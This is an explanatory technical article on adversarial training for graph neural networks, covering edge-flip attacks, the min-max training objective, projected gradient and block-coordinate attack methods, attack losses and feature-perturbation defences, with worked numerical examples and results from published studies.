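# Adversarial training for graph neural networks

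## Graph neural networks, edge attacks and the training objective

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of objects (nodes) and the links between them (edges), such as papers linked by citations or bank accounts linked by payments. Adversarial training is a method for making a model withstand deliberate tampering with its input. At each training step, an attack algorithm searches for the permitted change that most degrades the current model's predictions, and the model then trains on the changed input. This is the most widely studied defence for image classifiers, but it has worked less well for GNNs, especially against attackers who add or remove edges.

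Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls GNNs the default model class for relational data and surveys their use in fields including drug discovery, traffic forecasting, recommendation and fraud detection. In some of these fields, people profit from the model's errors. For example, spammers add false links to social networks, and fraudsters manipulate reviews.

### How a graph network classifies a node

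Most research on attacks uses node classification, the task of predicting a label for each node when only a few labels are known. Each row of the feature matrix $X$ describes one node on its own, for example by the words that appear in a paper. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins the pair and a 0 elsewhere. Cora, a standard benchmark, contains 2,708 papers in seven subject classes, with 5,429 citation links and 1,433 word features. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) trained on 20 labelled papers per class, about 5% of the nodes, and tested on 1,000 others.

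Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), remains the usual baseline. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

In this formula, $H^{(l)}$ holds the current representation of every node, one row each, and starts out as $X$. The weight matrix $W^{(l)}$, which training adjusts, transforms each row. $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with ones added along the diagonal, so that every node counts as its own neighbour. Multiplying by $\tilde{A}$ replaces each node's row with the sum of the rows for that node and its neighbours. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of $\tilde{A}$, written $\tilde{d}_i$ for node $i$. This matrix scales the contribution of node $j$ to node $i$ by $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\tilde{d}_j}$, which keeps the sums for well-connected nodes from becoming very large. $\sigma$ is a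 nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative values to zero.

Combining a node's representation with those of its neighbours in this way is called message passing. Kipf and Welling stacked two layers, so the prediction for a paper depends on papers up to two citations away. They turned the final representation into class probabilities and trained the model to lower a loss that is large when the model gives a low probability to the true class of a labelled node.

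### How one edge changes a prediction

Using a node's neighbours lets the model do well with few labels, but it also lets an attacker influence the node's prediction through those neighbours. In a simplified layer, each node has a single number, its evidence for class A over class B. The layer takes the plain average of this number over the node and its neighbours, and predicts class A if the average is positive. The scaling in a GCN reduces to this average when all the nodes involved have the same number of edges.

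Suppose a node has evidence 0.2 and two neighbours at 0.5. The average is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.4, and the model predicts A. An attacker adds one edge, to a node with evidence −2.0. The average becomes (1.2 − 2.0)/4 = −0.2, and the prediction changes to B, although the node's own features are unchanged. Deleting edges has less effect here, since removing both original edges still leaves the node with its own 0.2.

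With twenty neighbours at 0.5, the same added edge only lowers the average from about 0.49 to about 0.37, and the attacker would need six such edges to push it below zero. A node's degree, the number of edges that meet at it, therefore largely determines how easy it is to attack. Many nodes have few edges. In the citation network Cora-ML, most have a degree below three, according to *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023). In a GCN the new neighbour's degree also matters, because the factor $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\tilde{d}_j}$ gives a neighbour with few edges more weight than a hub.

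In this example, the attacker adds the edge after the model has been trained. This is an evasion attack, in which the parameters stay fixed and the attacker alters the graph on which the model predicts. Adversarial training for GNNs aims to defend against this kind of attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the model learns from corrupted data. Poisoning is usually harder to compute, because the attacker has to anticipate how the change will affect training. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) studied both kinds of attack.

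### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a small loss on the graph as it stands. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a small loss on the worst graph an attacker could produce. In the notation of Gosch and colleagues, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\tilde{G}\in B(G)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\ y_i\right)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $G$ the clean graph, $f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i$ the prediction for node $i$ given the changed graph $\tilde{G}$, $y_i$ that node's true label and $\ell$ the loss. The sum runs over the $m$ labelled nodes. The perturbation set $B(G)$ contains every changed graph that the defender assumes an attacker can produce, usually all graphs that differ from $G$ by at most $\Delta$ edge insertions or deletions. This limit, the global budget, is often given as a fraction $\varepsilon$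 of the edges. For Cora, a 5% budget allows 271 changes. Some attacks also have a local budget, which limits the changes at any one node.

The maximum is the inner problem, or inner maximisation, which attacks the current model by finding the permitted graph that raises the loss most while $\theta$ is fixed. The minimum is the outer problem, which adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the graph that the attack finds. Solving the two together exactly is too hard in practice, so training alternates between them. In every iteration, the algorithm attacks the current model, takes a training step on the resulting graph, and discards the graph. If training reused a fixed set of attacked graphs instead, the model could learn to handle those graphs and remain vulnerable to all the others.

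Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, were the first to train a GNN this way with a gradient-based attack on edges. They ran 1,000 training iterations with 20 attack steps in each, while ordinary training needed about 200 iterations. On Cora, changing 5% of the edges raised an ordinary GCN's error from 18.2% to 28.0%. The adversarially trained GCN had an error of 22.0% under attack and 18.1% on the clean graph, so the training did not seem to reduce clean accuracy. Gosch and colleagues later traced most of the gain to the learning setting, in which the test nodes are present during training.

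Later work mostly reports such results as robust accuracy, the accuracy on the test nodes after a particular attack with a particular budget. The number is meaningless unless both are stated. On Citeseer, another citation network, Gosch and colleagues found that an ordinary GCN classified 72.0% of test nodes correctly on the clean graph, 51.7% after an attack with a 10% budget and 38.0% with a 25% budget. The two figures after attack are upper bounds on the model's worst-case accuracy, because the attack may not have found the most damaging graph within the budget.

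### The image baseline

The objective came to graphs from image classification, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

with $x$ an image, $y$ its label, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution from which both come and $L$ the loss. The change $\delta$ must lie in a set $S$ of small changes, in which every pixel may move by at most a fixed amount. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, that amount was 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

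Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximisation by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond its limit. Training on CIFAR-10 used seven steps of size 2 for each image.

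Such steps are not guaranteed to end at the worst image, because the loss has many separate peaks. The case for PGD is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks, though far apart, had nearly the same height, so it mattered little which one the attack reached. For the outer problem, they relied on Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst input is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for their networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

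Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% after a 20-step attack. Later image models are much more robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 robust models for the same data and the same pixel limit. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, while the average robust accuracy is 53.44%. On clean images, these models are still on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

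### What is different on a graph

The image recipe depends on conditions that graphs do not meet, and the differences affect both halves of the objective.

An edge is either present or absent, so an attacker can't change it slightly, as they could a pixel. A gradient measures the effect of very small changes, so it only roughly predicts the effect of adding a whole edge. Trying every combination of edges is infeasible, because Cora's nodes form about 3.7 million pairs and the number of ways to choose 271 of them has more than 1,200 digits. Xu and colleagues therefore let edges take fractional values during the search and converted them to zeros and ones at the end.

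The prediction for a node depends on other nodes, whereas changing one training image doesn't affect the predictions for other images. An algorithm can therefore attack each image separately, and in the image objective the maximum is inside the average. In the graph objective the maximum is outside the sum, so the same changed graph is used for all the nodes. The dependence between nodes also lets an attacker change the prediction for a node without altering that node directly. Zügner and colleagues call this an influencer attack, and give the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the prediction for another account outside the fraudster's control.

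A person cannot look at a graph of thousands of nodes and judge whether an edit preserves a node's label, such as whether a paper with three new citations still belongs to its field. Images are easier to check. A photograph of a cat with slightly altered pixels still looks like a cat, which justifies training the model to call it one. But people sometimes misjudge altered images too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a 2024 paper on CIFAR-10, tested people on the altered images that its best network got wrong, and they also got many of them wrong. For graphs, Zügner and colleagues relied on statistics instead of human judgment, allowing only changes that kept the degree distribution close to the original. This makes a change hard to notice, but an edit can leave the degree distribution intact and still alter what a node's true label ought to be.

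In a network with $k$ layers, altering one edge can change the output for any node within $k$ steps of either end. This helps the attacker, who may damage predictions across a whole neighbourhood by changing one edge, but the attacker is also constrained. As Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, all predictions share one graph, so an edge that has to be present to mislead one node may have to be absent to mislead another, and changes in distant parts of the graph count towards the same limit. They used this to strengthen certificates, which are proofs that no change up to a given size can alter a prediction. On Citeseer, taking the shared graph into account raised the average number of provably harmless feature changes from 7 to 351.

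### What a defender could gain

The most dramatic results come from intrusion detection. In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026) used graphs whose nodes are network endpoints and whose edges are traffic flows, each of which the model labels as benign or malicious. Their attacker controls a compromised machine and hides its activity by opening harmless connections to random machines. Under these attacks, the average detection rate for the Menti botnet was 0.027 with the ordinary model and 0.926 with the hardened one. On clean traffic, both models had an F1 score of 0.996, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms.

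Menti was the best case, however, and the method departs from the min-max objective. Galli and colleagues made their training examples by a fixed rule, copying benign flows and reassigning them to endpoints with few connections, rather than searching for the flows that would hurt the current model most. The attack in the test also inserts benign flows, so it resembles the training examples. They warn that adversarial training generally works only against predictable attacks that look like the examples used in training.

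Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) came closer to the full method in a study of money laundering, *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*. At every training step, they computed a fresh attack on the current model that redirected payments to new recipients. They scored detectors by PR-AUC, which measures how well a model finds rare cases without raising false alarms and is 100% for a perfect model. On artificial graphs of 8,192 accounts, where the task was to recognise patterns such as payment cycles, redirecting 10% of the payments cut an undefended model's score from 99% to 80%. Adversarially trained models scored about 88% under attack and close to 99% without one. The training, validation and test graphs were generated separately, so the models could not benefit from having seen the test nodes.

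Heijmans and colleagues then turned to a benchmark of realistic simulated bank transactions and allowed the attacker only to redirect illicit payments to other criminal accounts, as a launderer plausibly could. A redirected payment is still illicit, so its label stays correct. The undefended detector lost up to a fifth of its PR-AUC. After training against attacks that redirected 20% of the illicit payments, the detector lost much less. Even when the attacker redirected half of them, its PR-AUC fell only about as much as an undefended detector's does under random redirection. The attacker in these tests knew the model and all its parameters, which few launderers would. When the attacker redirected 5% of the illicit payments or fewer, even the undefended detector lost less than 5% of its PR-AUC, so the defence has little to recover unless a launderer redirects a larger share of the payments.

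## Searching for the most damaging edges

The inner maximisation searches for the edge flips that raise the model's loss most. A flip adds an edge between two unconnected nodes or deletes an existing edge. Training can correct only the weaknesses that this search finds, so a model trained against a weak attack may still fail against a stronger one.

### Projected gradient ascent on edges

Xu and colleagues assign each pair of nodes a variable $s_i$, which is 1 if the attack flips the pair and 0 otherwise. A graph of $N$ nodes has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 has no gradient, so the attack relaxes the problem by letting $s_i$ take any value from 0 to 1. An unconnected pair then gets an edge of weight $s_i$, and a connected pair keeps an edge of weight $1-s_i$. A GCN can process these weights without modification, because its formula also works with fractions in the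 adjacency matrix.

Each step of the attack moves the variables uphill and then brings them back within the budget:

$$a = s^{(t-1)} + \eta_t\,\nabla_s L\left(s^{(t-1)}\right), \qquad s^{(t)} = \Pi(a)$$

Here $L$ is the loss of the fixed model on the relaxed graph, and $\eta_t$ is a step size that shrinks as the attack proceeds. After the uphill move, some variables may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, and their sum may exceed the budget $\Delta$. The projection $\Pi$ replaces $a$ with the nearest point that satisfies both limits. Xu and colleagues derived this point by minimising the squared distance to $a$ with a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for the budget, which gives

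$$\Pi(a)_i = \min\left(1,\ \max(0,\ a_i-\mu)\right)$$

The attack subtracts the same amount $\mu$ from every variable, then clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. If clipping alone gives a sum of at most $\Delta$, $\mu$ is zero. Otherwise, the attack chooses a positive $\mu$ so that the clipped values add up to exactly $\Delta$.

Suppose three flips have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 after the uphill move, and the budget is 1. The scores add up to 2, so the projection subtracts 1/3 from each to bring the total down to 1, which leaves about 0.57, 0.37 and 0.07. A fourth flip with a score of 0.2 would drop to zero without changing the other three results. Subtraction therefore eliminates the weakest candidates, whereas multiplying all the scores by a common factor would keep them all.

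When there are millions of pairs, the attack finds $\mu$ by bisection. The sum of the clipped values never increases as $\mu$ rises, so the attack tries the midpoint of an interval that contains the right value and keeps the half that still contains it. For the three flips, the interval runs from −0.6 to 0.9. The first midpoint, 0.15, gives a sum of 1.55, which is too high. The next, 0.525, gives 0.55, which is too low. After 11 halvings, the interval is less than 0.001 wide.

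Finally, the attack converts the $s_i$ back to whole edges by treating each one as a probability and flipping the corresponding pair independently with that probability. Xu and colleagues drew 20 graphs this way, discarded those that exceeded the budget and kept the most damaging of the rest. On Cora, with a 5% budget, this attack raised a GCN's error to 28.0%. A greedy attack, which makes one flip at a time, reached 25.2%. DICE, a simple rule that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, reached only 18.9%, hardly more than the error on the clean graph.

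### How a gradient can misjudge a flip

The simplified layer that averages a node's evidence with that of its neighbours shows how much a gradient can differ from the effect of fully flipping an edge. Take a node with evidence −0.2 and a single neighbour with evidence 1.0. The average is 0.4, so the model predicts class A. The attacker can make only one flip, either deleting the edge to this neighbour or adding an edge to a node with evidence −0.5.

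| Flip | Average when the flip has weight $s$ | Slope at $s=0$ | Average after the whole flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the existing edge | $(0.8-s)/(2-s)$ | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Add the new edge | $(0.8-0.5s)/(2+s)$ | −0.45 | 0.10 |

An attacker relying on the slope would add the new edge, and the model would still predict class A. Deleting the existing edge would have changed the prediction to B. The slope is misleading because a deletion leaves fewer terms in the average, so its effect grows as the edge is removed, while an addition brings in another term, so its effect weakens as the edge is added. At a node with many neighbours, one term barely changes the average, and the slope is nearly right. The error is largest at nodes with few neighbours, which are also the easiest to attack.

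Taking many small steps can correct this mistake. If the attack raises both weights together, the slope for the addition is steeper only until the weights add up to 0.4. After that, the slope for the deletion is steeper, and once the budget is used up, the projection gradually shifts the whole budget to the deletion. An attack that used only the first gradient would add the edge.

The effect of one flip can also depend on other flips. In the earlier example, the node with evidence 0.2 and two neighbours at 0.5 has an average of 0.4. Adding an edge to a node with evidence −1.0 lowers the average to 0.05, which still gives class A. Adding edges to two such nodes lowers it to −0.16, which changes the prediction. Neither flip reduces accuracy on its own, and after both, a third flip at the same node does no further damage.

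An attack can avoid gradients altogether, for example by using evolutionary search. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) uses a brute-force attack on single nodes, which tries every possible flip and makes the one that helps the attacker most. This measures the effect of each flip exactly, but it needs a new prediction for every candidate. It also still chooses flips one at a time, so it can miss combinations that do more damage.

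### The relaxation gap

The most damaging relaxed graph may do more damage than any real graph within the budget. Suppose two separate nodes each have an average of 0.4, made up as in the last example, and each could gain an edge to a node with evidence −3.0. With a budget of one flip, the relaxed attack can give each node half an edge. Both averages then fall to (1.2 − 1.5)/3.5, or about −0.09, and the model gets both nodes wrong. In a real graph, the attacker can add only one of the two edges, so the model gets only one node wrong. This difference between the relaxed and discrete solutions is the relaxation gap. Mujkanovic and colleagues consider this gap and limited scalability the two biggest drawbacks of projected gradient attacks on graphs.

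The final sampling can make the attack even less damaging, because the projection enforces the budget only on average. With the probabilities 0.57, 0.37 and 0.07 from the projection example, 26% of draws contain no flip, 50% contain exactly one, and 24% contain more than one and exceed the budget. When the budget is large, roughly half of all draws exceed it. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the first draw with the $\Delta$ flips with the highest values, which guarantees at least one valid graph. The paper also recommends monitoring the relaxation error. If the loss falls sharply when the attack goes from fractional to whole edges, the relaxed loss overstates how vulnerable the model is to real changes.

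### Choosing the attack loss

The attacker wants to lower accuracy, but accuracy changes only when a prediction changes class, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack has to maximise a smoother quantity instead. The obvious candidate is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which for one node is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the model's probability for the true class.

Cross-entropy is a poor attack objective when many nodes share one budget. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker can lower the true class's probability $p_y$ either from 0.55 to 0.45 at one node or from 0.05 to 0.01 at another. The first change turns a correct prediction into an error and raises the loss by $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$. The second can't reduce accuracy, because the model already misclassifies that node, but it raises the loss by $\log 5 \approx 1.61$. An attack that maximises cross-entropy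 will therefore use its budget on the second node.

Geisler and colleagues observed this on PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, when they attacked a one-layer GCN with a budget of 1% of the edges. The cross-entropy attack used much of its budget on nodes that the model had already misclassified before the attack. In some other runs, the loss rose throughout the attack while accuracy first fell and then recovered almost to its clean level.

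They compared several alternatives based on the margin $m$, which is the model's highest raw score for any wrong class minus its raw score for the true class, before it converts scores into probabilities. The margin is negative when the prediction is right and positive when it is wrong. The table gives their results for a GCN on Cora-ML after projected gradient attacks with a 10% budget. The GCN's clean accuracy was 82.7%.

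| Attack loss | Formula for one node | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_y$ | 72.0% |
| Margin | $m$ | 73.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | $\min(m, 0)$ | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | $-\log p_y$, for correctly classified nodes only | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | $\tanh(m)$ | 66.2% |

The plain margin loss has the same slope everywhere, so the attack gains as much from pushing a misclassified node further into error as from pushing a correctly classified one towards it. This does no harm when the attack targets a single node, and Mujkanovic and colleagues use a margin loss in that case. The Carlini–Wagner loss, adapted from attacks on image classifiers, becomes flat once a node is misclassified, but it has the same slope for all correctly classified nodes. The attack may therefore spread its budget over confident predictions without changing any of them.

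Masked cross-entropy should solve both problems, since it ignores misclassified nodes and is steepest at correctly classified nodes near the boundary. Geisler and colleagues proved that a greedy attack with this kind of loss is optimal if the attacked nodes don't influence one another and the number of edge flips needed to misclassify each node depends only on its margin. The loss did work well in greedy attacks, where it lowered the GCN's accuracy to 64.1% with the same 10% budget, compared with 73.6% for ordinary cross-entropy.

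In the projected gradient attack, however, masked cross-entropy did no better than ordinary cross-entropy. Geisler and colleagues attribute this partly to the projection. Once a node is misclassified, its flips receive no more gradient, but the projection keeps subtracting $\mu$ from their weights at every step. The weights shrink until the model classifies the node correctly again, and this cycle can repeat for the rest of the attack.

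The tanh margin avoids this because its slope, $1-\tanh^2(m)$, is 1 at the boundary and falls to 0.42 one unit away on either side and 0.01 at three units. The attack therefore concentrates on nodes close to the boundary, pushes them until they are safely misclassified, and then turns to others. The tanh margin was not always the strongest loss. When Geisler and colleagues used the perturbed graphs computed on the GCN against a model with a more robust way of combining neighbours, accuracy was 75.8% with the tanh margin and 74.5% with cross-entropy. On the GCN itself, changing the loss made more difference than choosing between a greedy and a projected attack. This may explain why the greedy attack was clearly weaker in the earlier comparison by Xu and colleagues, which did not include the newer losses.

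### Fitting the search into memory

The projected gradient attack keeps a variable for every pair of nodes, which becomes impossible on large graphs. OGB arXiv, a citation network from the Open Graph Benchmark, has 169,343 papers and about 1.17 million links. Its full adjacency matrix has about 28.7 billion entries and takes up 115 GB at four bytes per entry. A list of the existing edges takes only 23 MB, but the attack also has to consider edges it could add.

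The attack needs more memory than the matrix alone takes up, because computing gradients requires storing intermediate results. On PubMed, the matrix takes 1.56 GB, but an attack takes about 20 GB. OGB arXiv has 8.6 times as many nodes and therefore 74 times as many pairs, so an attack would need about 1.5 TB if memory grows in proportion to the number of pairs. Storing each undirected pair once instead of twice would only halve these amounts.

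Geisler and colleagues solved this with projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a small, changing selection of pairs. It relies on the fact that the final solution contains at most $\Delta$ flips, so nearly all the variables will end up at zero and the attack doesn't need to store them. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a block of $b$ pairs at random and start their variables at zero. All other pairs stay as they are in the clean graph.
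2. Compute the gradient for the pairs in the block and move their variables uphill.
3. Project the variables onto the budget by bisection, as before.
4. Keep the pairs whose variables are above zero, and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half of the variables are above zero, replace the half of the block with the lowest values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds. Then stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the remaining variables with smaller and smaller steps.
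6. Take the variables from the round with the highest loss, draw several discrete graphs and return the most damaging one within the budget.

The attack's memory use now grows with $b$ instead of the square of the number of nodes. Gosch and colleagues used blocks of 3 million pairs when they tested models on OGB arXiv. The values for one block take 12 MB and cover about one in 4,800 of the 14.3 billion possible pairs. Even if the attack replaced the entire block in each of 400 rounds, it would examine only about 8% of all pairs.

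The attack will therefore miss many of the best flips, but this seems to matter little as long as it finds enough good ones. On Cora-ML with a 10% budget, PR-BCD reduced the GCN's accuracy to 64.5%, slightly below the 66.2% from the attack on all pairs. On larger graphs, Geisler and colleagues found that small blocks did weaken the attack, though more rounds could make up for this. A greedy version, which immediately flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block, reduced the same GCN's accuracy to 62.2%. Its main drawback is that it rarely reverses a flip, which Geisler and colleagues consider a particular problem in attacks on models other than a GCN.

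PR-BCD is also fast. Training an ordinary model on OGB arXiv for 500 epochs and then attacking it for 500 rounds took less than two minutes in total. But the attack has to run the model and compute gradients through it, so it can't use less memory than the model does. On a graph of 2.4 million products, a three-layer GCN needed roughly 30 GB for ordinary training alone.

Other attacks adapt the method slightly. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) applies the block scheme to graph changes made before training. LR-BCD, by Gosch and colleagues, uses a different projection to also limit the changes at each node.

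### The training loop and its cost

Geisler and colleagues thought their attacks were well suited to adversarial training but left such training for future work because of the extra computation. Gosch and colleagues then built a training procedure around PR-BCD and LR-BCD. Each epoch updates the model's parameters once, since the whole training graph serves as one example.

1. Train the model on the clean graph for ten epochs. This warm-up makes the later training more stable.
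2. In every later epoch, attack the current model on the training graph with 20 attack steps and convert the result into a discrete graph.
3. Update the model's parameters once to lower the loss on this attacked graph.
4. Attack the updated model on the validation graph, which contains labelled nodes set aside from training, and record the loss.
5. Save the parameters if this loss is the lowest so far. Stop after 200 epochs without an improvement, or after 3,000 epochs at most, and return the saved parameters.

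The procedure chooses which version of the model to keep by its loss on an attacked validation graph. Choosing the version with the lowest loss on clean validation data could select an early one that predicts well without an attack but is not yet robust. Gosch and colleagues use the tanh margin for both the attack and the parameter update, so the update lowers the same quantity that the attack raises, as the min-max objective requires. Xu and colleagues use cross-entropy for both.

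Most of the computation goes into the attacks. In each epoch, the procedure computes 20 gradients for the attack on the training graph, one for the parameter update and 20 for the attack on the validation graph. Ordinary training needs only one gradient per epoch. The earlier method of Xu and colleagues required about 21,000 gradients for a full training run, compared with 200 for an ordinary GCN.

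On OGB arXiv, adversarial training with LR-BCD took about 10 seconds per epoch and less than 20 GB of memory, so the full 3,000 epochs would take a little over eight hours on one graphics processor. Gosch and colleagues estimate that the method of Xu and colleagues would need several terabytes of memory on the same graph. LR-BCD has the same theoretical complexity as PR-BCD, so its limit on changes at each node should add little time or memory.

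To reduce computation, the attack runs for far fewer steps during training than in the final test. Gosch and colleagues used 20 steps in training, but for the test they ran PR-BCD for 400 steps and then fine-tuned the result for another 100. Twenty steps will often fail to find the most damaging graph, so the model trains against a weaker attack than the one used in the test. With LR-BCD, they made the training steps 20 times larger to compensate for taking fewer of them.

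Starting from the result of an earlier attack can make a short attack more effective. In Xu and colleagues' training algorithm, each attack starts from the previous iteration's fractional flips instead of from zero. A single update changes the model only slightly, so the old flips are probably still harmful and the attack can improve on them. Xu and colleagues did not measure how many steps this saves, and still ran 20 steps in every iteration. Their algorithm also doesn't sample whole edges during training, so the model learns from fractional edges that no attacker could produce. Gosch and colleagues start each attack from the clean graph and train on whole edges.

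A faster alternative is to compute one gradient and make all the highest-ranked flips at once, which would reduce each attack in the training loop from 20 steps to one. Mujkanovic and colleagues use such a single-step attack for quick experiments when they design an attack on a new defence, then move on to projected gradient attacks because these are stronger. A single-step attack cannot revise its choice, so in the example with two possible flips it would add the edge that leaves the prediction unchanged. Greedy attacks that recompute the gradient after every flip can take account of earlier flips, but they don't save computation. A 5% budget on Cora would require 271 gradients per attack, more than 13 times as many as the projected attack's 20 steps. The greedy version of PR-BCD avoids this by making many flips in each round, so the number of gradients no longer depends on the budget.

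## Perturbing features, hidden layers or spectra instead of edges

Searching for damaging edges is slow and inexact because an edge is either present or absent. Several methods instead perturb continuous quantities, such as the node features, the output of a hidden layer or the singular values of the adjacency matrix. Gradients approximate the effect of small changes to these quantities well, and the attack doesn't have to round its result to whole edges.

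Papers on these methods often mix two aims. Training on perturbed inputs can regularise a model, which helps it generalise from few labels and raises its accuracy on the clean graph. It can also protect the model against an attacker. Higher clean accuracy is not evidence of protection, and a model that withstands small feature changes may still fail when an attacker adds an edge.

### Perturbing node features

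Deng, Dong and Zhu (2019), in *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, adapted a method from semi-supervised learning. Ordinary adversarial training needs the true label of each example it attacks. Virtual adversarial training tries to change the model's own current prediction instead, so it also works on unlabelled nodes. For a node $u$, it measures the change by

$$\mathrm{LDS}(u, r) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(y \mid X_u, \hat{\theta})\ \|\ p(y \mid X_u + r,\ \theta)\right)$$

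Here $X_u$ holds the features of every node that can influence the prediction for $u$, and $\hat{\theta}$ is a fixed copy of the current parameters. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. The attack looks for the perturbation $r$ that maximises this quantity while its length stays below a limit $\epsilon$. The model then trains on

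$$L = L_0 + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_u E_u + \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_u \mathrm{LDS}(u, r_u)$$

where $L_0$ is the usual loss on the labelled nodes. $E_u$ is the entropy of the prediction for $u$, so the second term rewards confident predictions.

On a graph, the perturbations for different nodes interfere because the perturbation for one node changes its neighbours' features, which also feed into other predictions. When the algorithm computes all the perturbations together, they add up, and the sum may exceed the limit without being the worst case for any node. Deng and colleagues proposed two remedies. S-BVAT perturbs a random sample of, for example, 100 nodes whose neighbourhoods do not overlap. O-BVAT optimises one perturbation matrix $R$ for the whole graph over ten steps, maximising the average divergence minus a penalty $\gamma\|R\|_F^2$ on the size of $R$.

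The table gives their test accuracies on clean graphs. Nell is a graph built from a knowledge base.

| Training | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Nell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 81.5% | 70.3% | 79.0% | 66.0% |
| Random feature noise | 82.3% | 71.4% | 79.2% | 65.9% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 82.8% | 73.0% | 79.5% | 66.0% |
| S-BVAT | 83.4% | 73.1% | 79.6% | 66.0% |
| O-BVAT | 83.6% | 74.0% | 79.9% | 67.1% |

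The gains in clean accuracy are modest but fairly consistent. Random noise alone accounts for more than a third of O-BVAT's gain on Cora, although the results with noise varied by about two points between runs. To assess robustness, Deng and colleagues measured how much feature perturbations could still change the predictions, and found less change after training with S-BVAT or O-BVAT. The training minimises this same quantity, which concerns only features.

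*Virtual Adversarial Training on Graph Convolutional Networks in Node Classification* (2019) presents a parallel method, also meant to improve generalisation. One variant perturbs only selected entries of sparse feature vectors, which saves computation when each node has thousands of possible features but uses only a few.

Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, brought the edges into the loss but still perturbed only the features. Their attack changes the features of node $i$ so that its prediction differs as much as possible from those of its neighbours $\mathcal{N}_i$:

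$$r_i = \arg\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i} d\left(f(x_i + r),\ f(x_j)\right)$$

The function $d$ measures how much two predictions differ. Training adds the same sum, evaluated at $r_i$, to the ordinary loss, and this moves the prediction for the perturbed node closer to those of its neighbours. Feng and colleagues reported that this improved a GCN's accuracy by 4.51%, with larger gains at nodes with few edges. They considered using the graph attacks available at the time, but those attacks produced a separate altered graph for each target node, which would have taken too much memory.

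The regulariser relies on neighbours usually belonging to the same class. This is reasonable for a clean citation network, but an attacker who inserts an edge chooses a neighbour from a different class. A model trained to match a node's prediction to those of its neighbours, even when the node's own features suggest another class, could be easier to mislead this way. The gain in clean accuracy therefore does not show whether the method helps or hurts against edge attacks.

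Kong and colleagues (2020) reduced the computation needed for feature perturbation with FLAG (Free Large-scale Adversarial Augmentation on Graphs). Its objective is the same as for images, except that $\delta$ is now a limited change to the node features. FLAG starts from random noise and takes several gradient steps that increase the loss. Each backward pass yields gradients for both the features and the parameters. FLAG uses the feature gradient to strengthen the perturbation and saves the parameter gradient, then combines the saved gradients into one update after the last step. Ordinary projected gradient training uses the intermediate steps only for the attack. FLAG's main purpose was to improve accuracy on ordinary test data, including on large graphs.

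### When a feature change can stand in for an edge

The averaging layer from the earlier examples shows how large a feature change has to be to match an inserted edge. Suppose a node's average covers $n$ values, its own and those of its neighbours, and equals $a$. A new edge to a node with evidence $z$ changes the average by

$$\frac{na+z}{n+1} - a = \frac{z-a}{n+1}$$

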